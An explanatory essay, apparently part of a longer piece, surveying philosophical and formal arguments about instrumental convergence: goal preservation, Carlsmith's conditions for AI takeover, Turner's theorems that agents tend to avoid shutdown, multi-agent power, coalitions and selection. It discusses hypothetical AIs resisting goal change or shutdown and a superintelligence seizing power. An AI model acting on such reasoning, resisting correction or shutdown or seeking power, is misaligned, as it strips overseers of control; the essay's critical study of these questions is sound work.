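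Gallow points out, however, that other agents tend to force more decisions on Sia, so a future without them might leave her fewer choices. They may also respond unpredictably to an attack, so attacking them would leave more to chance. Both considerations could make her less likely to get rid of them. Gallow's results concern agents whose desires are drawn at random, so they do not apply to a population without desires, such as bacteria.

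### The timing problem

Gallow's analysis supports keeping one's goals more strongly than anything else on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires it. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis is about means-rationality, so the question is whether an agent that drops a goal thereby neglects a means to it.

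*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The paper argues that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time, because there was no cake to refuse on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

The argument fits the wide-scope reading of what instrumental rationality demands. Suppose a man intends to get fit and believes that he must exercise to do so, but does not intend to exercise. On this reading, he can become coherent by deciding to exercise, giving up on fitness, or ceasing to believe that exercise is necessary. Critics object that dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*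 notes. But if dropping the goal is allowed, Ronya has done nothing wrong.

A critic replies with a variation on another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to prevent one. Southan and his co-authors answer that means-rationality does not forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

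The dispute depends on how an agent evaluates a future in which it will want something else. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day and can switch overnight to wanting and making ten cakes a day. If it judges both days by today's goal, keeping the goal yields twenty paperclips of value and switching yields ten. If it judges each day by that day's goal, ten paperclips and ten cakes count as much as twenty paperclips, so it has no reason to prefer either option. Another commenter cites work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who conclude that an agent will resist a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current one. An agent that judged each day by that day's goal would have an odd incentive to switch to whatever goal is easiest to achieve. Southan says that his argument assumes neither kind of agent. In his view, abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, but it does not leave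 anything dissatisfied either.

People seem to have goals of both sorts. A smoker might take a pill that ended his craving for cigarettes, but a mother who wants her son to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring, because he would then be in more danger. Marian's critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue in the way the mother wants her son to be safe. Southan is right that instrumental rationality alone does not determine which sort of goal an agent has. He also accepts that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to protect its goals, and says he is not predicting that AIs will change their goals.

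If dropping a goal is rational but not required, we should expect a mixed population, and the mix may change over time. Suppose 100 agents change their goals freely, and each year one in ten of those still doing so adopts, by chance, a goal like the mother's and protects it from then on. After 20 years, only about 12 will still change their goals freely. The rest will preserve theirs, although none had a reason to do so before acquiring a goal of that kind.

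The timing problem also leaves most of the resources available. If Marian loses interest in the wall, her paint and brushes remain, and her neighbour can use them. Still, agents that expect to lose their goals soon have less reason to save for them, so a population whose goals all change quickly might not accumulate much.

### When seeking power is worth it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the power-seeking argument Thorstad examines, concedes part of the objection. In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he says that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, as he has himself. Showing that an AI has some incentive to seek power is not enough, because its other motives and options matter too.

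Carlsmith therefore lists the conditions an AI must meet before it will seek power in the way people fear. It must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider a plan for taking power. It must also care, at least a little, about what happens in the world over a long enough period to get power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers helpful but have no time to hack into them. Finally, taking power must be better, all things considered, than the AI's best alternative.

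He illustrates this last condition with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50 per cent chance of success, and if she succeeds she will have to live on the run. Suppose she values staying in her job at 50, the money and life on the run at 80, the lying and stealing at −20, and failure at −100. The expected value of the attempt is 0.5 × (80 − 20) + 0.5 × (−100) = −20, which is less than 50, so she stays in her job. She would attempt the theft only if she valued the money and life on the run at more than 220.

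Carlsmith's framework also shows when the traditional argument could do without a strong form of convergence. Suppose the employee has a 99 per cent chance of success and finds a method she hardly objects to, which she values at −5. Even if she values the money at only 60, the attempt is now worth 0.99 × (60 − 5) − 0.01 × 100, or about 53, slightly better than staying. Carlsmith thinks a similar case underlies the classic literature. A superintelligence that could take over the world very easily, and in many different ways, would not have to worry about failing and could probably find a method it considered acceptable. It would then only need to value having taken over slightly more than its best alternative.

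This answers Thorstad's point about bank robbers only in part. A person who dislikes the idea of ruling the world will not do it just because it has become easy, and Thorstad thinks most people dislike the idea. Gallow would add that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so saying that a takeover has few drawbacks already assumes something about the agent's desires. Carlsmith himself thinks it is unclear whether a superintelligent agent would have enough incentive to take over. He finds it worryingly plausible that one could gain such an overwhelming advantage, but thinks humanity should try to prevent this and may well succeed.

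In a population of roughly equal rivals, no single agent has that advantage. Each would face determined opposition and a serious risk of failure, so the case for seizing power is usually weaker than for a lone superintelligence, unless some of the rivals combine. But Carlsmith's conditions concern agents that seek power deliberately, and a population can accumulate resources without meeting them. The committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot stick to a project, but it can enlarge its budget because that takes only one vote. The bacteria in the dish accumulate sugar even though they meet none of the conditions.

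## What the power-seeking theorems show about agents that do not maximise anything

Gallow and Carlsmith both consider agents that pick whichever option they value most. Many members of a real population instead settle for something acceptable, follow a rule or act more or less at random. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, keeping one's options open is best for most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) found much the same tendency in agents that do not choose the best option, including some with no goals at all.

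### Counting goals

Suppose a robot sits on a charging dock with two buttons. The red button switches it off for good. The green one releases it into the house, where it will settle permanently in the kitchen, library or garage. We don't know which of these four outcomes the robot wants, so we consider every way of assigning them the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose a robot can press a red button, which turns it off, or a green button, which lets it reach any one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. In six of them, being off has the highest reward, so a robot that maximises reward should press red. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so it should press green. Green is the better choice three times as often because it leads to three possible outcomes and red leads to only one.

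We can reach the same answer without a full count. If an assignment favours red, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen, the library or the garage produces an assignment that favours green. Every assignment that favours red therefore has three counterparts that favour green, and no two assignments share a counterpart.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this in a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The proof requires that the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other. For example, staying in the kitchen is a copy of being off, since in both cases the robot remains in one state for ever. Their result about shutdown assumes that the agent aims for the highest average reward over unlimited time, so whatever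 the robot collects in the hallway makes no difference. Under that assumption, most ways of arranging the rewards make it best to avoid a permanent shutdown. They also make it best to avoid walking into a ghost in the video game Pac-Man, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's own score.

"Most" here counts every arrangement of the rewards equally. It is not the probability that a real robot will have a reward of that kind. An engineer who wants the robot to switch itself off can give that outcome the reward of 4, and the other 23 arrangements then won't affect what the robot does.

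The paper measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If we draw the reward for each outcome uniformly at random between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Being released has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. A driver might be able to reach two shops by the back road, or those two and a third by going through the town centre. Unless she wants the third shop, the centre is a detour. Turner and colleagues give an example of a detour in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

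### Why the agent need not be a maximiser

The swapping argument depends only on the rewards redirecting the robot when they are swapped, so it also applies to a robot that doesn't pick the best outcome. A robot that always picked the worst outcome would press red when being off had the lowest reward, which also happens in six of the 24 assignments. The same swaps would send it into the house in the other 18.

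Suppose a decision procedure takes some setting, such as a list of rewards, and produces a probability for each outcome. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure "retargetable" from red to green if some rearrangement turns every setting that makes red more likely into one that makes green more likely. If n such rearrangements exist and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour green as favour red. For the reward-maximising robot, n is 3. Turner and his earlier co-authors had only conjectured that a larger set of options would produce a proportionally stronger tendency.

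The setting does not have to describe what the agent wants. One of the paper's examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and leads to death if the number is 1 and to survival otherwise. We could build it as a machine that has a dial and values nothing. Five of its six settings lead to survival, and it meets the definition because turning the dial from 1 to any other number redirects it from death to survival.

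### Satisficers, random agents and creatures of habit

The table applies this to several versions of the robot. The share is an average over the 24 assignments of rewards.

| How the robot decides | How often it presses green | Does the theorem predict a lean towards green? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 3/4 | Yes |
| Picks evenly among outcomes worth 3 or more | 3/4 | Yes |
| Picks a final outcome at random | 3/4 | Yes, trivially |
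| Picks a button at random | 1/2 | No |
| Always presses red | 0 | No |

An agent that accepts any good-enough outcome is a satisficer, a term associated with the economist Herbert Simon. If the robot's standard is 3, two of the four outcomes meet it. In 12 of the 24 assignments, both are rooms, so the robot certainly presses green. In the other 12, one is a room and the other is being off, so the robot is equally likely to press either button. No assignment makes it more likely to press red than green.

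This depends on the robot choosing evenly among the acceptable outcomes. Suppose instead that the robot considers being off first and accepts that outcome unless it is the worst of the four. It then switches itself off in 18 of the 24 assignments, and the theorem does not apply, because no single rearrangement would reliably redirect the robot. Much everyday satisficing looks more like this. A diner who orders the first acceptable dish on the menu will often order a starter, because starters are listed first, even if most of the dishes are main courses.

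One of the two random robots chooses a destination, while the other chooses only a movement. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The button-presser technically meets their definition, because no setting makes it favour red, so there is nothing to redirect. But this implies only that the number of settings favouring green is at least n times the number favouring red, and both numbers are zero. If we add a second red button, the robot will press green only a third of the time and no longer meet the definition.

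In the paper's main example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent choosing among movements can even be more likely to die than to survive. The player starts with five possible moves. If four led to death and only climbing down the ladder were safe, an agent that moved at random would die four times in five. An agent that chose its first move only for the reward attached to that move would also die under most reward functions.

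The robot that picks a random outcome tends towards open options as much as the maximiser does, but it is an odd example of an agent without goals. Once it has picked the garage, it has to find a way there, and another way if someone shuts the door. If changing behaviour when the usual means stops working is the test of having a goal, the robot has one until it arrives. A bacterium, or a program that follows a fixed rule, is usually more like the button-presser or the robot that always presses red. The tendency towards open options therefore seems weakest in the systems that most clearly lack goals, unless their rules or surroundings produce it.

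An indifferent robot, which gives all four outcomes the same reward, could behave in any of these ways, depending on how it breaks ties. Tarsney leaves such agents out of his analysis on the grounds that they effectively have no final goals.

### A committee with circular preferences

Inconsistent goals can also mean that the theorem doesn't apply to a decision-maker. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's project x is to dissolve their committee, while projects y and z would keep it going. Their majority preferences still form a cycle, and they always vote on y against z first. As before, that order leads to x, so the committee dissolves itself.

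Of the six ways to relabel the projects in the members' rankings, three leave the circle as it is and three reverse it, so that y beats x, z beats y and x beats z. In the reversed circle, z wins the first vote and then loses to x. The committee dissolves itself in all six cases, even though two of its three options would have kept it going.

If the members drew lots for which project came last on the agenda, each project would win a third of the time, and the committee would survive two times in three. So circular preferences are compatible with a tendency to keep options open, but a fixed agenda can override the preferences completely.

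### Ability, and what training produces

An agent also has to be able to reach the outcomes its settings favour. DQN, an early algorithm that learns from rewards by trial and error, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to the rewards could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, can find and return to many parts of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable and have a stronger tendency to seek power.

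Turner has since qualified how the theorems apply to trained systems. Both papers describe an agent's goals with a reward function, but the rewards given in training need not become the trained agent's goals. They strengthen some patterns of behaviour, which may have different results in new surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote. Turner says the first paper makes the mistake of equating reward with the agent's goals very strongly, and the second does so less, but he still considers the results informative about agents that care about things like the number of diamonds or paperclips in the world.

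The second theorem can still apply after this correction, because the setting can be the reward used in training and the decision can be whatever the trained agent does. We then need evidence that changing the reward would change the trained agent's behaviour in the way the theorem requires, but we don't need evidence that the agent wants the reward.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney returns to agents that maximise expected utility and asks how far power can predict their choices. He defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose one option over another if the first leaves open every lottery the second does, and more. Survival roughly fits this condition, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing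 and so bring about what would have happened had it died. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Imagine that the robot's final outcome will be settled by a draw, and it can influence the draw in one of two ways. A veto rules out one outcome and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. A boost gives one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The expected utilities depend on what sort of preferences the robot has:

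| Robot's utilities | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot that is easy to please takes the veto to avoid the one bad outcome, while a robot that is hard to please takes the boost to get the best chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent will tend to choose. To predict that, we would also need to know something about how the agent's utilities are spread.

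Prediction improves when an agent could gain close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the robot could choose an outcome and get it with a probability of 97 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of each of the others. This power is worth 0.97 to the hard-to-please robot, nearly twice as much as the boost. It is worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please robot, more than the boost but slightly less than the veto, which already gives it everything it wants. Tarsney makes corresponding exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has serious drawbacks. He also expects power to be a much weaker predictor in a world of many competing agents, where none can expect to get close to absolute power.

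The power-seeking theorems don't apply to agents that don't maximise anything. A robot that presses buttons at random is no more likely to choose near-absolute power than to choose a trivial reward.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad concentrates on the first theorem, though he expects many of his points to apply to its successors. One of his objections is that it supports the wrong conclusion, because it concerns avoiding shutdown rather than seeking enough power to disempower humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also prefer to be in a position to do so. Turner and his colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results. The difference matters for populations even if we set catastrophe aside, because an agent can keep its options open without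 gathering resources.

A more damaging objection is that the result depends on how outcomes are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If the red button led to a Dreamland with ten states, the robot would have 13 final outcomes instead of four, and red would be best for 10/13 of the arrangements, or about 77 per cent. The theorem's defenders must either accept that engineers could make robots safe by building a Dreamland or answer that a clever robot would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. But if ten dull states can count as one, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state.

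One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples suggests a partial reply. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they rearrange the rewards for items such as keys and swords instead of the rewards for individual screens. If the robot's rewards likewise depended on the items it could find in the house, extra ways of counting sheep would add nothing to the tally, since they involve none of those items. But somebody has to choose the list of items, and that choice assumes something about what the agent wants. Gallow reached a similar conclusion by a different argument.

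Thorstad also argues that we learn little about what an actual agent will do by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more arrangements of his values that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. The same might be true of an AI trained reasonably well. Turner and colleagues accept that designers do not choose rewards at random, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward without bad incentives.

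Suppose engineers make being off the best outcome for 90 per cent of robots, and the rest get shuffled rewards. By the theorem, 3/4 of the rest will press green, which is only 7.5 per cent of all the robots. The engineers' success rate matters far more here than the 3/4, and it can't be derived from the theorem.

The objections apply differently to agents without goals. The robot that picks a random outcome has no values to rearrange, so its three-in-four chance of pressing green is a direct prediction about its behaviour, and the objection about the old lady does not apply. But the Dreamland objection applies in full, because the robot's behaviour depends on how its list of outcomes divides up the possibilities. If the list included ten ways of counting sheep, the robot would choose one of them 10 times in 13.

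### From one robot to many

A population can tend to keep options open even if its members share no goal or have none. Suppose 1,000 robots each have their own dock, where a green button leads to three possible outcomes and a red button leads to one. Of these robots, 400 maximise rewards that we have shuffled independently for each robot, 300 pick an outcome at random and press the button that leads to it, 200 press a button at random and 100 always press red. We should expect 300 + 225 + 100 + 0 = 625 of them to press green.

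The prediction is less reliable if the robots are alike, as with the copies of Sia. If the 400 maximisers all have the same rewards, the expected total is 725 with probability 3/4 and 325 otherwise.

Consistency matters much more when the choice is repeated. Suppose the robots return to their docks every night and choose again each morning, considering only that day's rewards. Red still switches them off for good. A maximiser that keeps the same rewards either presses red on the first morning or never does, so 75 per cent of these robots are still running after ten mornings. If we reshuffle a robot's rewards each night, it has to avoid red ten times, and its chance of still running is (3/4)^10, or about 6 per cent. Yet both kinds of robot have the same three-in-four chance of pressing green on any one morning. A robot that presses a random button has a (1/2)^10 chance of still running, or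 about 0.1 per cent.

The reshuffled robot's goals are consistent within each day but not across days. Such an agent can favour actions that keep more options open in every decision and still be very likely to end up in a state it cannot leave.

These calculations also assume that each robot has its own house. If 625 robots entered one house, the rooms might fill up, and each robot's options would then depend on what the others did. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking by one agent disempowers others, which is a question for multiplayer game theory. The released robots also have not accumulated anything yet. They can go to more places, but they have no more energy than they had on the dock.

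## Agents with different goals joining forces on shared means

Robots that share a house might compete for its rooms, but they might also have reason to cooperate. A robot that wants to reach the kitchen and one that wants to reach the garage would both benefit from a better charging dock, and two robots can repair a dock more easily than one. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* generalizes from such cases, claiming that the more members a group has, and the more their goals vary, the more general the means they will pursue together.

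### The argument from crowds

Two agents whose goals differ without conflicting have reason to cooperate if some action would help both of them and neither could do it as easily alone. For example, a baker and a brewer in the same valley need different equipment, but a grain store or a road to the nearest town would help them both.

A larger group can choose from more projects, but each new member may have no use for something the others want. When a carpenter joins the baker and the brewer, the grain store no longer suits everyone, though the road still does. The essay concludes that any project that still suits a large and varied group must be useful for a great many purposes, and that breadth of use is what makes a means instrumentally convergent.

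The essay predicts that large coalitions will form around general means even when no project suits everyone, provided that the total benefit grows more than proportionally with the number of participants. Suppose 45 people could use the road, 15 could use the grain store, and each participant in a project gets a benefit equal to its number of participants. Someone who could use either would get 45 from joining the road project and 15 from joining the grain store project. Even if she found the grain store twice as useful, it would give her only 30, so she should still choose the road. If each participant's benefit didn't depend on how many joined, she would choose the grain store because it is more useful to her.

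Omohundro and Bostrom expect convergence to be stronger in agents that are more rational and have more ambitious goals. In the essay, it depends instead on how many agents there are and how much they differ. The means may also differ slightly from those in the usual thesis. A group should want to get better at communicating and organising, and it may prefer resources that members can share freely, such as an administrator's password, to resources they must split, such as money.

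The essay also suggests that both differences might disappear if we treated the group as a single agent. Serving many people's goals at once resembles having one very ambitious goal, and better communication within a group resembles better thinking within a mind. The comparison works less well for a group like the committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe, which agrees on a budget but has no consistent ranking of its goals.

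### How many members have to agree

The way a group decides strongly affects which proposals pass. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a specific means useful and a 90 per cent chance of finding a general one useful, and that members vote for whatever is useful to them. The table gives the chance that each proposal passes.

| Proposal | All 10 must agree | All 50 must agree | Majority of 10 | Majority of 50 |
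|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific means | 0.000006 | Almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| General means | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.998 | Almost 1 |

Among ten members, unanimous support is about 59,000 times as likely for the general means as for the specific one. But unanimity becomes less likely as the group grows. Only about one in 200 groups of 50 members would unanimously support the general means. For a group of that size to have an even chance of unanimous support, the probability that a means is useful to each member would have to be nearly 99 per cent.

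In a group of 50, a majority will almost certainly support the general means and reject the specific one. This result is more favourable to the essay, but it does not show that larger groups demand ever more general means. A large group that decides by majority will pass almost any means that is useful to clearly more than half its members. If a means has a 60 per cent chance of being useful to each member, it has a 63 per cent chance of winning a majority among ten members and a 90 per cent chance among 50.

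A larger group is better at screening out specific means when there are many of them. If ten members consider 20 specific projects, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will win a majority by luck. With 50 members, the chance is about 2 per cent.

All these figures assume that whether a means is useful to one member is independent of whether it is useful to another. If the road would help everyone as long as the town keeps its market, and nobody otherwise, then a 90 per cent chance that the market survives gives the road a 90 per cent chance of helping every member, whatever the size of the group.

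### Free riding

People can all agree that a road would be useful and still not build it. Suppose 50 people in the valley can each contribute £100, and every £100 spent on the road is worth £5 to each of them. If everyone contributes, each pays £100 for benefits worth £250. But someone who keeps her £100 while the other 49 pay still gets benefits worth £245. Whatever the others do, contributing costs her £100 and brings her only £5. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays and the road isn't built.

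This is free riding, and it does not require conflict over final goals. A larger group does not solve it. With 500 people in the valley, each contribution would produce £2,500 in total benefits, but the contributor would still get only £5.

Returns that grow more than proportionally can help, depending on their shape. Suppose the road is worthless unless it reaches the town, which takes all 50 contributions. If the other 49 people have paid, the last person would lose £250 by refusing and save only £100, so she should pay. But if she expects anyone else to refuse, she should refuse too. If 40 contributions are enough, ten people can use the road without paying, and everyone would prefer to be among them.

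One solution is a pledge that binds each signer only if everyone else signs. Another is a compulsory levy. Both require somebody to keep records and punish those who don't pay, which gives a group a further reason to want better organisation. But enforcement also costs money, and people can free ride on that too.

### Sharing, dividing and excluding

Agents have more reason to keep others out of a coalition when the means has to be divided. If a password is worth £10 to anyone who knows it, 50 members can all use it and get £10 each. If they instead find £500 in cash and share it equally, they also get £10 each. But 26 of them could vote to keep the cash for themselves and get about £19 each. Those 26 would gain nothing by keeping the password from the others.

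But if the members' goals conflict, they may not want to share even a resource that isn't depleted by use. An administrator's password, for example, might let one person delete a file that another wants to keep, so each may want to be the only one who has the password. The essay's case for freely shared resources therefore depends on its assumption that goals don't conflict.

Conflict can also prevent two sides from cooperating to acquire a means, even as each accumulates it separately. Suppose two rival camps have 100 units of resources each, and each camp's chance of getting its way equals its share of the total. A joint project that gave each camp another 100 units would leave both chances at a half, so neither would give up anything for it. But if one camp gains 100 units alone, its chance rises to two thirds. The other camp can restore the balance by doing the same. If the extra units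 are easy enough to get, both camps end up with 200, although neither would have agreed to a joint plan to double their resources.

Agents may also join forces against outsiders, and a coalition can gain resources this way even when the population as a whole loses them. For example, three villages might each have 100 sacks of grain. Any two could seize the third's grain, but the fighting would destroy 40 sacks. The winners would then have 130 sacks each, while the total across all three villages would fall from 300 to 260.

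Such a coalition may not last long enough to attack. If villages A and B agree to split the grain equally, C can offer B 150 of the 260 sacks to change sides, which would leave C with 110 instead of nothing. A can then offer C 130, and so on. However any two villages split the grain, the third can offer one of them more.

Readers of the essay raised similar doubts. One commenter suggests that members who dislike the group's drift towards general means could coordinate to stop it. Another cites the film *Highlander*, in which immortals kill one another until only one is left to claim the prize. This commenter wonders whether people cooperate only because each can achieve so little alone. That fits the essay's assumptions, since an agent that could build the road by itself would have less to gain from the others.

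### Measuring power in a game

To study such cases more precisely, we need a measure of power that takes account of other agents. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends Turner's earlier single-agent measure to several agents. Holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, it finds the best expected reward an agent could get for each goal it might have, and takes the average.

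Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. They prove that the players' powers add up to at least that total, and equal it only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making the best possible response to the others.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the players' powers can add up to more than the points available. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, so each round is worth 1 point in total. If one player always chooses rock and the other always chooses scissors, each has a power of 1, because the first already wins and the second could win by switching to paper. Their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point whatever they do, so their powers add up to 1.

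As players improve, they make fewer mistakes for others to exploit, so their total power tends to fall. Stavrianos and Turner take this to support the idea that agents start to fight over resources only once they are sufficiently advanced. But the theorem covers games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so it assumes conflict from the start. It doesn't apply to the baker and the carpenter, who can both gain from a road.

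For players with identical rewards, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that total power equals what the players would have if everyone did exactly what each of them wanted. This can't be true of every way of playing, because even players who want the same thing have to coordinate. Suppose meeting at the beach is worth 2 to each of two friends, meeting at the park is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each goes to the park because she expects the other there, neither can get more than 1 by changing only her own plan.

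Most groups fall between these extremes. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes a measure of how far the players' interests agree but leaves open how it relates to the scarcity of power. It also considers bargaining, where each player's surplus is how much more she gets than she would without cooperation. Suppose the baker can guarantee herself 4 and the carpenter 3, and together they can produce 13 to divide. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of their surpluses, so the baker gets 7 and the carpenter 6, a surplus of 3 each. They disagree about how to divide the 13, but both prefer this deal to none.

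### Unrelated goals in a maze

The crowds essay predicts that agents will cooperate when their goals are unrelated but do not conflict. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) ran computer experiments on agents with unrelated goals and found that they mostly competed.

Harris and Suo simulated two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, moving around a maze of 31 cells. They drew each agent's rewards at random, independently of the other's. The human first learned the best behaviour for its rewards while the AI moved at random. They then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response. They repeated this for many pairs of rewards and measured each agent's power, for every pair of positions, as its average future reward.

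They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' powers. A correlation of 1 would mean that positions which were good for one agent were equally good for the other, and −1 would mean that their interests were exactly opposed. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could block each other's way:

| Agents | Can pass through each other | Can block each other |
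|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases. The human usually had more power when the AI was in a dead end than when it was at a junction. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both wanted to avoid standing next to each other, but increased it between far-sighted agents. The AI had the most power when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, but only if it gave enough weight to distant rewards.

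An earlier experiment in the same series, on a nine-cell grid, tested how similar the agents' goals had to be to remove the conflict. The correlation between the agents' powers rose to zero when their rewards were identical in about a fifth of the draws and unrelated in the rest. When the rewards were always identical, the powers matched perfectly.

These results are weaker evidence against the crowds essay than they first appear. Harris and Suo attached rewards to pairs of positions, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced a new set of rewards. The two agents' rewards were statistically unrelated, but each agent's rewards depended on where the other was standing. If they had depended only on the agent's own position, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could have affected the other and the correlation would have been zero. The maze also had no shared means, such as a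 road, for the agents to build together.

The human was at a further disadvantage because it could not adapt to the AI, so its measured power was lower than it could have been. Two equally capable agents might not have the same conflict. Harris and Suo say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples and the degree of competition seems to depend strongly on the environment.

Another experiment in the series suggests why far-sighted agents might want the same things. Harris and Suo put a single agent in a maze and found that a short-sighted agent had roughly equal power at every junction, while a far-sighted one had most power in a few cells near the centre. If many far-sighted agents enter the same maze, they may all want those cells. Harris and Suo call this only a hint of competition, since the experiment had one agent.

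A reader of that work pointed out that having fewer options can sometimes help an agent. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price for a car between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, and the seller believes him, she does best to accept $5,000, so he gets a better deal by giving up options. Harris replied that whether such a commitment helps depends on the context, but that having the option to make one is valuable. This adds to the difficulty Tarsney found in ranking options by power, because the value of an option depends on how other people respond to it.

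A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that power will be shared. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a team of AI agents trained only to do a task well may come to depend on one member. If that member fails or turns against the others, everyone's reward collapses. The villagers would face a similar risk if they gave one person the only key to the road's toll gate because that was the cheapest plan. Li and Dennis therefore propose training that also limits the concentration of power.

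### When a coalition has goals of its own

So far, each member has joined a coalition for her own reasons. Some philosophers think that a coalition can also become an agent with goals of its own. Pettit (2003) argues for this in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, using a problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the baker, the carpenter and the potter manage the road together. They agree that they should impose a levy if and only if the road will need repairs and there is no other way to pay for them.

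| Member | Will the road need repairs? | Is a levy the only way to pay? | Should we impose a levy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carpenter | Yes | No | No |
| Potter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Pettit argues that any group that declares purposes will face this dilemma and must make its collective judgements consistent. It can do so by letting the votes on the first two questions settle the third, but it will then impose a levy that two of its three members think is unjustified.

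On List and Pettit's account, fifty people who vote for a road are not an agent merely because they agree. A better candidate would be a group that keeps track of its commitments, corrects inconsistencies between them and changes its plans when it has to. If a landslide closed the road, for example, the group might start a ferry. Such a group might go on seeking money for transport after its original members had left, whereas a looser coalition would probably break up once its members no longer benefited.

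Critics reply that members can vote tactically. The carpenter believes the road will need repairs, but she doesn't want a levy. If she votes "no" on the first question, the majority will say that no repairs are needed, and there will be no levy. Two of the group's three members then privately reject its official belief. To understand why the group holds that belief, we have to look at what the carpenter wants.

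*Accounting for groups* adds evidence from a powerful international regulatory board. List and Pettit's argument relies on several conditions about how a group combines its members' judgements, and the paper uses the board to show how each can fail in practice. It explains these failures through the actions of individuals, and suggests that there may be more than one kind of group agency.

The two views lead to different advice for someone who wants to stop the levy. If the critics are right, she should find out what each member wants and how each is likely to vote. If the group reasons as Pettit describes, persuading its members that the levy is a bad idea may achieve nothing, because two of the three already think so. She would have to change the group's answer to one of the first two questions, or the rule that connects those answers to the third.

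## Convergence by selection and scarcity, without goals

Agents join a coalition because they see some reason to, but selection can produce convergence without such reasons, as it did in the bacteria that stored sugar. Omohundro and Bostrom attribute convergence to agents' reasoning. Under selection, it results from survival and growth instead, so the members of a population can have conflicting goals or none.

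### Firms that happen to make money

The economist Armen Alchian made an early version of this argument about business firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began with a problem in the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. A manager choosing between two products does not know what either will earn. One may earn more on average but carry a bigger risk of loss, so the aim of maximising profit doesn't settle which she should choose.

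The firm can carry on if it takes in more than it spends, and it closes if it keeps losing money. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, not earn as much as it could have, just as a slow runner wins a race if the others are slower. It also doesn't matter whether the firm made its money by calculation or by luck.

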